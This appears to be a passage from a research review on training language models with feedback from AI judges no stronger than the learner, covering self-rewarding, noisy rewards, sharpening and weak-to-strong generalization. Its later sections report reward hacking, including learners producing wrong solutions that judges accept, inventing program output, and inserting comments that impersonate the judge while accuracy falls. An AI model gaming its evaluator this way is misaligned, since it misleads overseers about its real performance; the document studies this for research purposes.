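The results may differ because of where the compared answers came from. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, one answer in each pair came from the teacher. When the teacher is GPT-4 and the learner has seven billion weights, the teacher's answer will usually win, so the preferences largely repeat what the learner has already learned by imitation. In the dialogue experiment, the learner received scores for its own new answers throughout training. The two results are compatible if a learner gains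 little from preferences for the answers of a teacher it has already copied, but can still use preferences to choose among its own answers.

How much a model gains also depends on the model itself, so the judge is not always the reason a model fails to improve. Sharma and colleagues swapped the training pairs of two learners, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Mistral reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% with pairs that included Llama's. Llama reached 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's.

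### Training on questions the learner always gets right

The outcomes measured so far were preferences, which can improve without the learner becoming more accurate. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, measured accuracy against an answer key. Their learner, the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, answered grade-school mathematics questions eight times each, and they kept the 2,302 questions it got right every time. A judge then compared the eight solutions to each question in pairs and ranked them by how many comparisons each won.

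Since all the solutions were correct, the judge had to assess qualities such as clarity and efficiency. This is a demanding test of self-judging, but it doesn't show whether the learner can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers trained the learner on the rankings with two methods, DPO and σ-RRHF. DPO used the best and worst solutions to each question. σ-RRHF trained the learner to imitate the best of the eight solutions and to give higher-ranked solutions higher probabilities. The learner scored 67.8% on the test questions before training, and training it to imitate its own correct solutions raised this to 68.1%.

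| Source of the ranking | Accuracy after DPO | Accuracy after σ-RRHF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, a stronger judge | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| The learner's certainty while writing | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| The learner as judge | 69.3% | 55.4% |
| Random numbers | 67.7% | 64.6% |

The learner's own judgments produced a gain of 1.5 points with DPO, about a fifth of the gain from the stronger judge, but a loss of more than 12 points with σ-RRHF. Part of that loss comes from the method, since training on random rankings also lost about three points. But the learner's own rankings did far more damage than random ones, so they must have been consistently misleading.

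A comparison of the two judges supports this. For each question, Hiss and colleagues measured how well the learner's ranking of solutions matched Qwen3-30B's, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). The average was −0.20, and the rankings were positively related on only 28% of the questions. A score of −0.20 means the judges put two solutions in the same order roughly 43% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

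Random mistakes would bring the correlation close to zero, but not below it. The learner must therefore have tended to prefer solutions with some quality that the stronger judge disliked. That quality may be related to how certain the learner was of each successive word when it wrote a solution. Qwen3-30B tended to prefer solutions that the learner had written with more certainty (a correlation of 0.56), while the learner as judge tended to prefer those it had written with less (−0.20). If judges simply favoured familiar text, the learner should have preferred the solutions it had written with more certainty.

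The learner may also have been a poor judge because it was a base model. The researchers had to show it a worked example of judging and force it to end with a verdict, so its preferences may partly reflect the prompt. They attribute the difference between the training methods to how much of the ranking each one uses. DPO uses only the first and last solutions, whereas σ-RRHF fits the whole order, so the learner picks up more of the judge's bias. DPO also limits how far the learner can drift from its starting point.

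An instruction-trained version of the same model scored 84.3% before training, 84.1% after training with itself as the judge, and 84.4% after training with the stronger judge. Much of what the base model learned from the stronger judge may therefore have been what ordinary instruction training already provides.

Self-judging worked better on arithmetic. The learner initially solved 10.6% of a set of sums with many large numbers. The researchers trained it on easier sums that it always got right. Imitating its own solutions raised its accuracy to 14.6%, and σ-RRHF raised it to 18.8% with the learner as judge and 19.7% with Qwen3-30B as judge. On these sums the two judges' rankings had a weak positive correlation, 0.15 on average. A judge of the learner's own strength can evidently be nearly as useful as a stronger one on one kind of mathematics and harmful on another.

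The learner's own judgments also helped on sums that it usually got wrong. An answer key ensured that every preferred solution was right and every rejected one wrong. DPO raised accuracy to 29.6% when the researchers chose the right and wrong solutions at random, and to 34.9% when they used the learner's judgments to choose them.

### Larger learners

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divided the work similarly with larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The models acted as coding agents that tried to fix problems in real software, and each project's tests determined whether an attempt succeeded. If every attempt at a problem fails, methods such as GRPO provide no training signal, even if some attempts came much closer than others.

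The learner therefore compared its failed attempts in pairs. It chose the attempt in each pair that had made more useful progress, for example by searching the right part of the code, and rated its preference as slight, clear or strong. These verdicts became a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15. A successful attempt earned 1, so a failed attempt could never score higher than a successful one. The judge was always the current version of the learner, so it changed during training.

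Compared with training on test results alone, self-judging raised the 14B model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, from 32.1% to 34.7% and the 32B model's from 34.4% to 35.5%. On a second set, SWE-bench-Live Lite, the rates rose from 6.3% to 8.1% and from 7.7% to 8.6%. Random bonuses of the same size did not reproduce the gains.

The 32B model's gain of 1.1 points is uncertain. Its success rate without self-judging had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across repeated evaluations, and repeating the evaluation doesn't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. Still, self-judging did better in all six comparisons across the two sets of problems.

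The judge and the learner in this experiment had the same weights, but the judge's prompt included a correct fix for the problem, which the learner never saw while it worked. The gain therefore can't be credited to the model's unaided judgment.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also gave the judge outside information. The judge, a frozen copy of the learner, checked answers to medical and scientific questions against criteria supplied with each question. The researchers then divided the reward among the words of each answer according to how much each word had contributed to the judge's verdict. With Llama 3.1 8B as both learner and judge, this method scored 68.9 on academic questions, compared with 65.9 when every word received the same credit. A stronger model that took no part in the training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, assigned these scores.

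A good list of criteria may make the judge's strength less important. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the criteria, prompts and starting learner the same and changed only the judge. A judge with 32 billion weights gave results competitive with those from a judge with 235 billion weights and from a leading commercial model. The commercial judge rewarded longer answers, so the learner hit its length limit more often.

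A judge's accuracy does not fully predict how much a learner will gain. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best learner was trained with a probe built on Qwen3-1.7B. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state rather than its written verdict. As measured by GPT-4o, this learner was better than one trained with a larger judge that wrote out its verdicts. Larger probes tended to give all the answers in a group similar, extreme scores, which gave GRPO less signal to train on.

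Small judges can also mislead a learner. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), learners trained with 1.7-billion-parameter judges eventually earned very high scores from those judges, while their scores from a much larger model fell.

A learner can also fail to improve when its judge is larger than it is. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a learner with 1.5 billion weights that trained on mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) when the reward came from the answer key, but stayed flat when the reward came from judge models. The judge Qwen2.5-7B accepted one solution in which the learner added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

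## How can feedback no better than the learner still teach it?

In the summarization experiment by Lee and colleagues, a learner improved by training on feedback from a judge that often disagreed with people. At least three mechanisms could produce this result. A comparison between two poor answers can still point toward better ones. Random mistakes in the labels can cancel out over many pairs. Training can also increase how often a learner gives the good answers it already sometimes produces, which is called sharpening. The three can work together, but they require different things from the annotator.

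### Learning from the difference between two poor answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of comparisons by using a trivial measure of quality, the number of bold headings in an answer. They trained some copies of Llama 3.2 3B to imitate answers with a certain number of headings, and used DPO to train others to prefer one number of headings to another.

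| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Preferring one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

By this measure, an answer with three headings is worse than what the model already wrote, so imitating such answers lowered its heading count. Training the model to prefer three headings to two raised the count to 81. The DPO loss depends on $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$, so what the two answers share largely cancels, leaving a push toward more headings. Comparisons can therefore give training a direction without a stopping point. Nothing in these pairs marked three headings as enough, and the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading.

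The effect was much smaller when the pairs differed in general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B on 50,000 prompts, and its average score over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

Geng and colleagues' largest experiment started from an eight-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. In the original recipe, GPT-4o scored answers from much larger models, at a cost of about $10,000, and training on this data raised the model's average over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.0. Geng and colleagues replaced these answers and scores with answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, always labelled as better, and answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, always labelled as worse. The trained model averaged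 63.4, although the two Qwen models averaged only 57.5 and 45.8 themselves.

The researchers labeled these pairs by assuming that the larger model's answer was better, without using a judge. GPT-4o agreed with their labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can improve by learning from answers no better than its own, but it doesn't show that a weak judge can rank those answers correctly. Model size also can't help rank two answers by the same learner, which is what a self-judge has to do.

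Models with equal averages can also differ widely on individual subjects. Qwen 2.5 3B solved 63.1% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and the learner solved 31.2%, so the learner's rise to 42.6% may be ordinary teaching by a stronger model. The instruction-following results are better evidence, because the learner rose from 71.3% to 78.6% even though Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 64.0%.

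Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models to find which improved the learner most. The learner's gain grew with the difference in quality between the two answers until that difference reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the learner to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 14B or 32B model made it worse. In these two cases training had lowered the probability of both answers, and the researchers suspect this does harm when both are much better than the learner's own.

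They also proved that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in a much simpler setting. Each model is a yes-or-no classifier, which can be pictured as an arrow in a many-dimensional space. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. An 80% accurate student is 36 degrees off, and teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% are 54 and 72 degrees off. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves its arrow, on average, in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's. If both teachers' arrows have length 1, they reach 0.59 and 0.31 along the correct direction. The difference, 0.28, is positive, so this part of the movement brings the student's arrow closer to the correct one.

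The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors, and it does harm if it adds to the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost at right angles and hardly affect each other. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with these accuracies can improve the student, provided training stops before the teachers' errors build up. The proof relies on drawing the teachers at random, and a copy of the student is not a random teacher because its errors point the same way as the student's.

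### Random errors cancel, but systematic errors don't

Suppose an annotator labels each pair correctly with probability $a$, and its mistakes have nothing to do with what the answers contain. A correct label pushes the learner one way, and a wrong label pushes it equally far the other way. The average push, compared with that from perfect labels, is

$$a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$$

An annotator that is right 65% of the time therefore leaves 30% of the clean signal. At 50% nothing is left, and below 50% the learner moves the wrong way. The noise from each pair does not shrink with the signal, so reaching the same signal-to-noise ratio takes about $1/0.3^2$, or 11, times as many pairs. The factor $2a-1$ is exact for the first step of DPO. Later, DPO stops separating better answers from worse ones once the learner's implied probability of preferring the better one reaches 65%, so random errors also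 limit how far the learner moves.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the corresponding result for GRPO with a judge that accepts or rejects single answers. If $q$ is the share of the learner's answers that are wrong, it changes over training time $\tau$ at the rate

$$\frac{dq}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{t-f}{s}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

Here $t$ and $f$ are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, $\eta$ is the size of the training steps, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Wrong answers die out if $t$ is greater than $f$ and take over if $f$ is greater. When the judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers, $t - f$ equals $2a - 1$. The lenient and strict judges in the earlier filtering example were both 68% accurate, but $t - f$ is 0.30 for the lenient judge and 0.45 for the strict one. The learner would therefore learn one and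 a half times as fast from the strict judge.

In this theory, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $t-f$, as predicted. But real training runs for a limited time, so slower learning can leave a model less accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model reached 20.8% accuracy with correct rewards and only about 15% with $t-f$ at 0.3.

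Other models tolerated more reward errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even though the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards and learned nothing with half the rewards reversed, as the theory predicts. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory doesn't predict. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best score on programming tests only from 0.892 to 0.869, in single training runs.

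An annotator that always prefers the longer answer is also right 65% of the time if the longer answer is better in 650 of 1,000 pairs. The random annotator's 350 mistakes follow no rule, so the learner can't reproduce them except by memorising the pairs. But one rule explains all 1,000 of the length annotator's labels, including the 350 wrong ones, so training on more pairs only reinforces that rule. The learner may improve at first, because longer answers are usually better, but it then keeps writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same distinction for human labels and argues that a reward model will probably learn any bias that consistently favours certain cues.

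In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors by adding them to a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, but the outcome was very different when the checker also accepted every answer containing a particular word.

When the reward was for using the word "Certainly", the learner began its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When the reward was for "python", it wrote a short program and then invented the program's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the rewarded habit goes along with correct answers. In both cases, once nearly every answer earns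 the reward, the learner has nothing more to learn from it.

The checker's error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value. In another, it accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, because it pushed the learner toward answers that were consistently off in one direction. Rejecting correct answers did less damage. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

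These errors were artificial, and natural ones sometimes do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Wrong programs did not become more common during training in any of three model families, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proved that some errors help, because training can otherwise stall on mediocre answers.

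A self-judge is likely to make errors linked to the learner's own confidence, which are a more harmful kind. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic with artificial rewards, to vary this link separately from the number of errors. A stronger link helped when the learner's most common answer was right and did harm when it was wrong. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones.

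Knowing the error rates doesn't solve this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed how to correct the rewards so that random errors no longer bias training. But Gupta and Joshi report that one of these corrections failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied.

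### Sharpening what the learner already does

A self-judge's link to the learner's confidence does harm when the learner is confidently wrong, but it is also the basis of sharpening. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the fact that a model cannot create information about the world by training on its own output. It may still hold knowledge that its ordinary answers don't show. They study a simple reward for bringing this out, the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to a whole answer:

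$$r_{\text{self}}(y) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before training. Its most probable answer is easy to recognise but can be hard to find. Suppose a model starts with method A 60% of the time and then splits evenly between ten ways of finishing, so each complete answer has a 6% probability. It starts with method B the other 40% of the time and then finishes the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a 36% probability. Choosing the most likely next step each time leads to method A and a 6% answer. Drawing several answers and comparing their probabilities quickly finds the 36% one. Sharpening trains the model to give that answer nearly every time without the search.

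How much sampling this takes depends on how often the model already gives its most probable answer, $y^\star$. Huang and colleagues measure this by averaging $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star)$ over the prompts. For a single prompt, the value is about 3 if $y^\star$ has a probability of 36% and 1,000 if it comes up once in a thousand attempts. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average. An answer with a probability of zero never turns up. The equation from Rad and colleagues has the same limit, because nothing changes when $q$ is 1.

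Sharpening improves accuracy only if the model's most frequent answers are usually right. Suppose a learner gives the right answer 60% of the time on each of 70 questions. On 30 others it gives the right answer 20% of the time and usually gives the same wrong one. Complete sharpening raises its accuracy from 48% to 70%, but the learner then gets the 30 hard questions wrong every time. A learner that answers "Jacob Zuma" more often than "Cyril Ramaphosa" would end up always answering "Jacob Zuma". Gupta and Joshi describe a study of self-generated rewards in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while their accuracy stayed flat or rose.

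In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, each model wrote 50 answers to a question and kept the one it gave the highest probability. This method beat a single random answer for every combination of model and task. It failed to beat choosing the most likely next word at each step when the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative, or when the method favoured short answers, which tend to have higher probabilities because they contain fewer words.

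Training on the selected answers made part of the gain permanent. Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% in relative terms on MATH, but by less than 2% on grade-school mathematics, compared with choosing the most likely next word. These figures are probably somewhat high because the researchers reported the best version from each training run.

Sharpening can also happen without useful feedback. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The cause is still disputed. A detail of the training method may have strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code, or Qwen may have already seen the test questions. Whatever the cause, a Qwen model's improvement is weak evidence that a judge taught it anything unless the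 study also tried random labels, as Hiss and colleagues and Wu and colleagues did.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extended the theory to repeated rounds, in which the current model's own log-probability is always the reward. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

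$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + r^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's average of $1/\pi(y^\star)$, $c$ is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives to its most likely answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ measures how far that answer stays ahead of the second most likely one. Because $r$ is less than 1, the second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

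The guarantee concerns only the model's confidence in its own favourite answer, so a model that always says "Jacob Zuma" satisfies it perfectly. Extra rounds can at most halve the bound, however many there are, because $c$ covers the starting model too. This means $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, so the second term is never larger than the first.

Most self-judging experiments use a written verdict instead of a log-probability. Huang and colleagues point out that a verdict is another kind of self-reward, but it can rank a different answer highest. If a learner writes the right solution to a Sudoku 5% of the time, a more common wrong solution may have a higher log-probability, but checking the rows and columns can identify the right one. How much a verdict adds depends on the generation-verification gap.

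### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied an annotator that was weaker than the learner. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then trained the same large model on correct labels to find its ceiling, and calculated

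$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. With the weakest teachers, it recovered about 25%, but also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. This amounts to combining sharpening with outside labels.

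The students did better than their teachers partly because they copied only some of the teachers' mistakes. Larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller ones did. But with longer training, many students began to learn the errors. If the researchers had been able to stop training at the best moment, the recovered share on the language tasks would have been about 15 points higher.

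The method worked worst for reward models, which are the closest to the judges discussed here. The student models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warned that the tasks might have been artificially easy for their students, because the students' original training text included examples of people performing them well.

Later work has mostly supported the view that weak labels bring out what the student already knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives this in a simplified model of reward learning. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses a simplified theory and tests on hundreds of partly trained models to argue that the student's original training is essential.

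Other studies have found limits to training on weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the teacher's quality restricts the student's and advises against training on them for too long. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that reward models trained on weak labels can lose their gains when the test preferences differ from the training ones.

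None of this applies directly to a judge of equal strength. If teacher and student are the same model with the same training, the ceiling equals the teacher's score, so there is no gap to recover.

### Predictions for an equal annotator

If a learner improves because of the difference between two answers, an annotator no stronger than the learner only has to rank most pairs correctly, and pairs that differ more in quality should be more useful. Two answers from the same learner are often about equally good, so choosing the best and worst of many should work better than comparing two at random. Labelling the learner's answers as better than a weaker model's should also help, and it requires no judge.

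If feedback works because errors cancel, two equally accurate annotators can have opposite effects. A model from another family should teach the learner better than a copy of the learner would, because its mistakes are less like the learner's, and collecting more pairs from it should help. Collecting more pairs from a copy should strengthen the mistakes it shares with the learner.

The grade-school mathematics experiment by Hiss and colleagues fits this only partly. The learner agreed with the stronger judge on only about 43% of pairs, so if the stronger judge was right, $2a-1$ is −0.14 and training should harm the learner. It did with σ-RRHF but not with DPO. DPO uses only the best and worst solutions, and the learner may have been better at identifying those than at ranking the ones in between.

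Pure sharpening should bring most of its gains early and stop once the learner gives nearly the same answer every time. It should help on questions the learner already tends to get right, but drawing many answers per question should solve no more questions after training than before. A different model of equal strength may recognise a right answer that the learner seldom writes, so its advantage over a self-judge should be largest on questions the learner usually, but not always, gets wrong.

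## When do the gains stop or turn into losses?

A judge's feedback stops helping when the judge can no longer tell the learner's better answers from the worse ones. It can do harm if the learner finds wrong answers that the judge accepts and training makes them more common. Harm is harder to notice than a lack of progress, because the judge's scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

### Preference pairs that grow alike

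In repeated self-rewarding, both answers in a preference pair come from the current learner, so the rejected answers improve along with the preferred ones. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports four rounds of this training on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the scores GPT-4o mini gave to preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers (the lists of numbers it uses to encode text) also became more similar.

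The effect on training follows from the DPO loss. For a single pair, let $\hat{r}$ stand for $\beta[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]$. The gradient of the loss, which determines how training changes the model's weights, is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat{r})\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

The factor $1-\sigma(\hat{r})$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals one half at the first step. The bracket is the change in the weights that would favour the preferred answer minus the change that would favour the rejected one. If the answers are close paraphrases, the two changes nearly cancel.

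Wang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the representations of the two answers. If the gradient varies smoothly with the representation, it can change by at most some finite amount $C$ per unit of distance, so

$$\big\|\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

As the representations move together, the update shrinks to nothing.

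The bound only limits how large an update can be, and $C$ differs from pair to pair, so it doesn't prove that real training stalls. In the experiment, training slowed but didn't stop. The learner's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over the four rounds. The shrinking gap in quality may matter more than the shrinking gradient. When two answers are almost equally good, a judge picks the better one only slightly more often than a coin flip would, so the factor $2a-1$ from the earlier analysis of random errors is close to zero.

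The proposed fix takes the two answers from different stages of training. Each round works as follows:

1. The current learner and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current learner scores all 14.
2. The current learner's best answer becomes the preferred one, and the worst of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers. If the current learner scores one of them above its own best, that answer becomes the preferred one.
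4. The current learner trains on the updated pairs.

Each round trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. GPT-4o judged the results, and the win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Model | Before | Ordinary self-rewarding | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
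| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

The fix helped the models with seven or eight billion weights most. Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. Without the temporary model, four rounds brought Llama 3.1 8B to 25.7%. Using old rejected answers resembles how Geng and colleagues paired a model's own answers with a weaker model's, which leaves the judge less to decide. The gains were also small on tests with answer keys. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53.0% to 55.0% with ordinary self-rewarding and to 56.3% with the fix.

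Replacing self-judging with Auto-J, a stronger, separate judge with 13 billion parameters, raised the raw win rate of ordinary self-rewarding from 19.7% to 28.9%. But the length-adjusted win rate was 19.6%, almost the same as with self-judging, so the extra wins probably came from longer answers.

### Tied scores

Under GRPO, the learner gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal scores, and partial ties lose information as well. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight answers, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.26, which gives the top six answers an advantage of +0.47 each, the next one −0.28 and the last one −2.56. Training therefore strongly discourages the worst answer but doesn't favor any of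 the top six over the others.

The researchers trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. A judge scored each answer on a list of criteria, with either a true/false mark or a 0-to-10 rating for each criterion. Ratings produced a smaller share of tied pairs than true/false marks in all eight combinations of trained model, judge and subject.

With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced a better learner than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. Yet the ratings were less accurate in all four combinations with this judge, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Less accurate judgments can therefore train a better learner if they distinguish between more of the answers. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. Both judges were larger than the learners, so the results don't show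 how well a judge of equal strength would work.

A finer scale might not help a weak judge under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the higher-scoring answer gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The results would be the same if seven scored 0 and one scored 1, so a difference that is pure noise affects training as much as a real one.

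### Learning to fool an equal judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang tested what happens when a judge does distinguish between the answers but makes mistakes that the learner can exploit. Wang first trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to imitate 2,000 worked solutions to grade-school math problems, then trained them with GRPO on 5,473 other problems. A frozen judge read each solution without the reference answer and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on the probabilities the judge gave to "Yes" and "No".

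The table shows the larger learner's results on 200 problems it had not trained on. Accuracy is the share of these problems it answers correctly when it chooses the most likely next word at each step.

| Source of reward | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 150 steps | Judge's acceptance before | Judge's acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 43% | 78% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% | 59% | 69% | 90% |
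| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 44% | 65% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61% | 46.5% | not recorded | not recorded |
| Answer key | 61% | 65% | – | – |

The first row is the cleanest test of equal strength. The judge and learner were the same size and from the same family, and the judge solved 60.5% of the problems itself. By the end, the judge accepted almost everything, and the learner's accuracy had fallen by 18 points.

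This learner's early gain came mostly from sharpening, which means it sampled its most likely answers more often. Accuracy on the solutions it sampled during training rose from 49% to 66% by step 50 and then fell, but its most likely answers were never more than 3.7 points more accurate than at the start. Haosen Wang examined the same pattern with the 3B judge at step 50, when the accuracy of randomly drawn answers had risen by 23 points but that of the most likely answers by only 3.5 (95% interval −2.4 to 9.4).

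The equation from Rad and colleagues doesn't predict the later losses because it treats $t$ and $f$ as fixed. At a threshold where the 1.5B judge accepted 80% of the right solutions ($t$), it initially accepted 56% of the wrong ones ($f$). Since $t$ was greater than $f$, the equation predicts that wrong answers will disappear. But $f$ climbed to 98% as the learner moved toward the kinds of wrong solution that the judge accepts. With $f$ that high, right solutions have almost no advantage left, and whatever else raises the judge's score can influence what the learner learns.

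The accepted wrong solutions contained no special phrases that trigger high scores. In a sample of 220, the first error was a wrong plan in 127 cases, an arithmetic mistake in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. These solutions can be convincing. In one, every step was correct until the learner added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and the 7B judge still gave it 0.82 out of 1.

The 1.5B learner improved when the same recipe was run with the answer key as a control, so it failed to improve under the judges because of their rewards. The control doesn't support that conclusion for the 0.5B learner, which gained only 2.2 points from the answer key (−1.5 to 5.9). But the weakest judges clearly damaged the 0.5B learner. Its accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge and to 2% with OLMo-2 1B, compared with 32% after the same number of steps with the answer key.

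These results come from small models and one set of easy problems, and the result for the equal pairing comes from two training runs. The judges had to answer in one word, without reasoning first, and the reward included no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each of these choices probably made the judge easier to fool.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in much more capable models. The learner was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could reason at length, and the researchers averaged eight of its verdicts on each solution. The judge solved 66.7% of the competition-style problems in the validation set. The learner started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

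Unlike the small learners, this one improved a good deal before it got worse. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for training with the answer key, and then declined while the reward continued to rise. It also used cruder tricks, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The hacking started sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of marking one. Adding a critic that argued against each solution delayed the decline.

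### The judge's accuracy or its lead over the learner

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the learner. If the damage depends on the gap in strength between the two, a judge that was good enough to train last year's model may not be good enough to train this year's. The rival view is that the damage depends on the judge's accuracy and that the learner's strength makes little difference.

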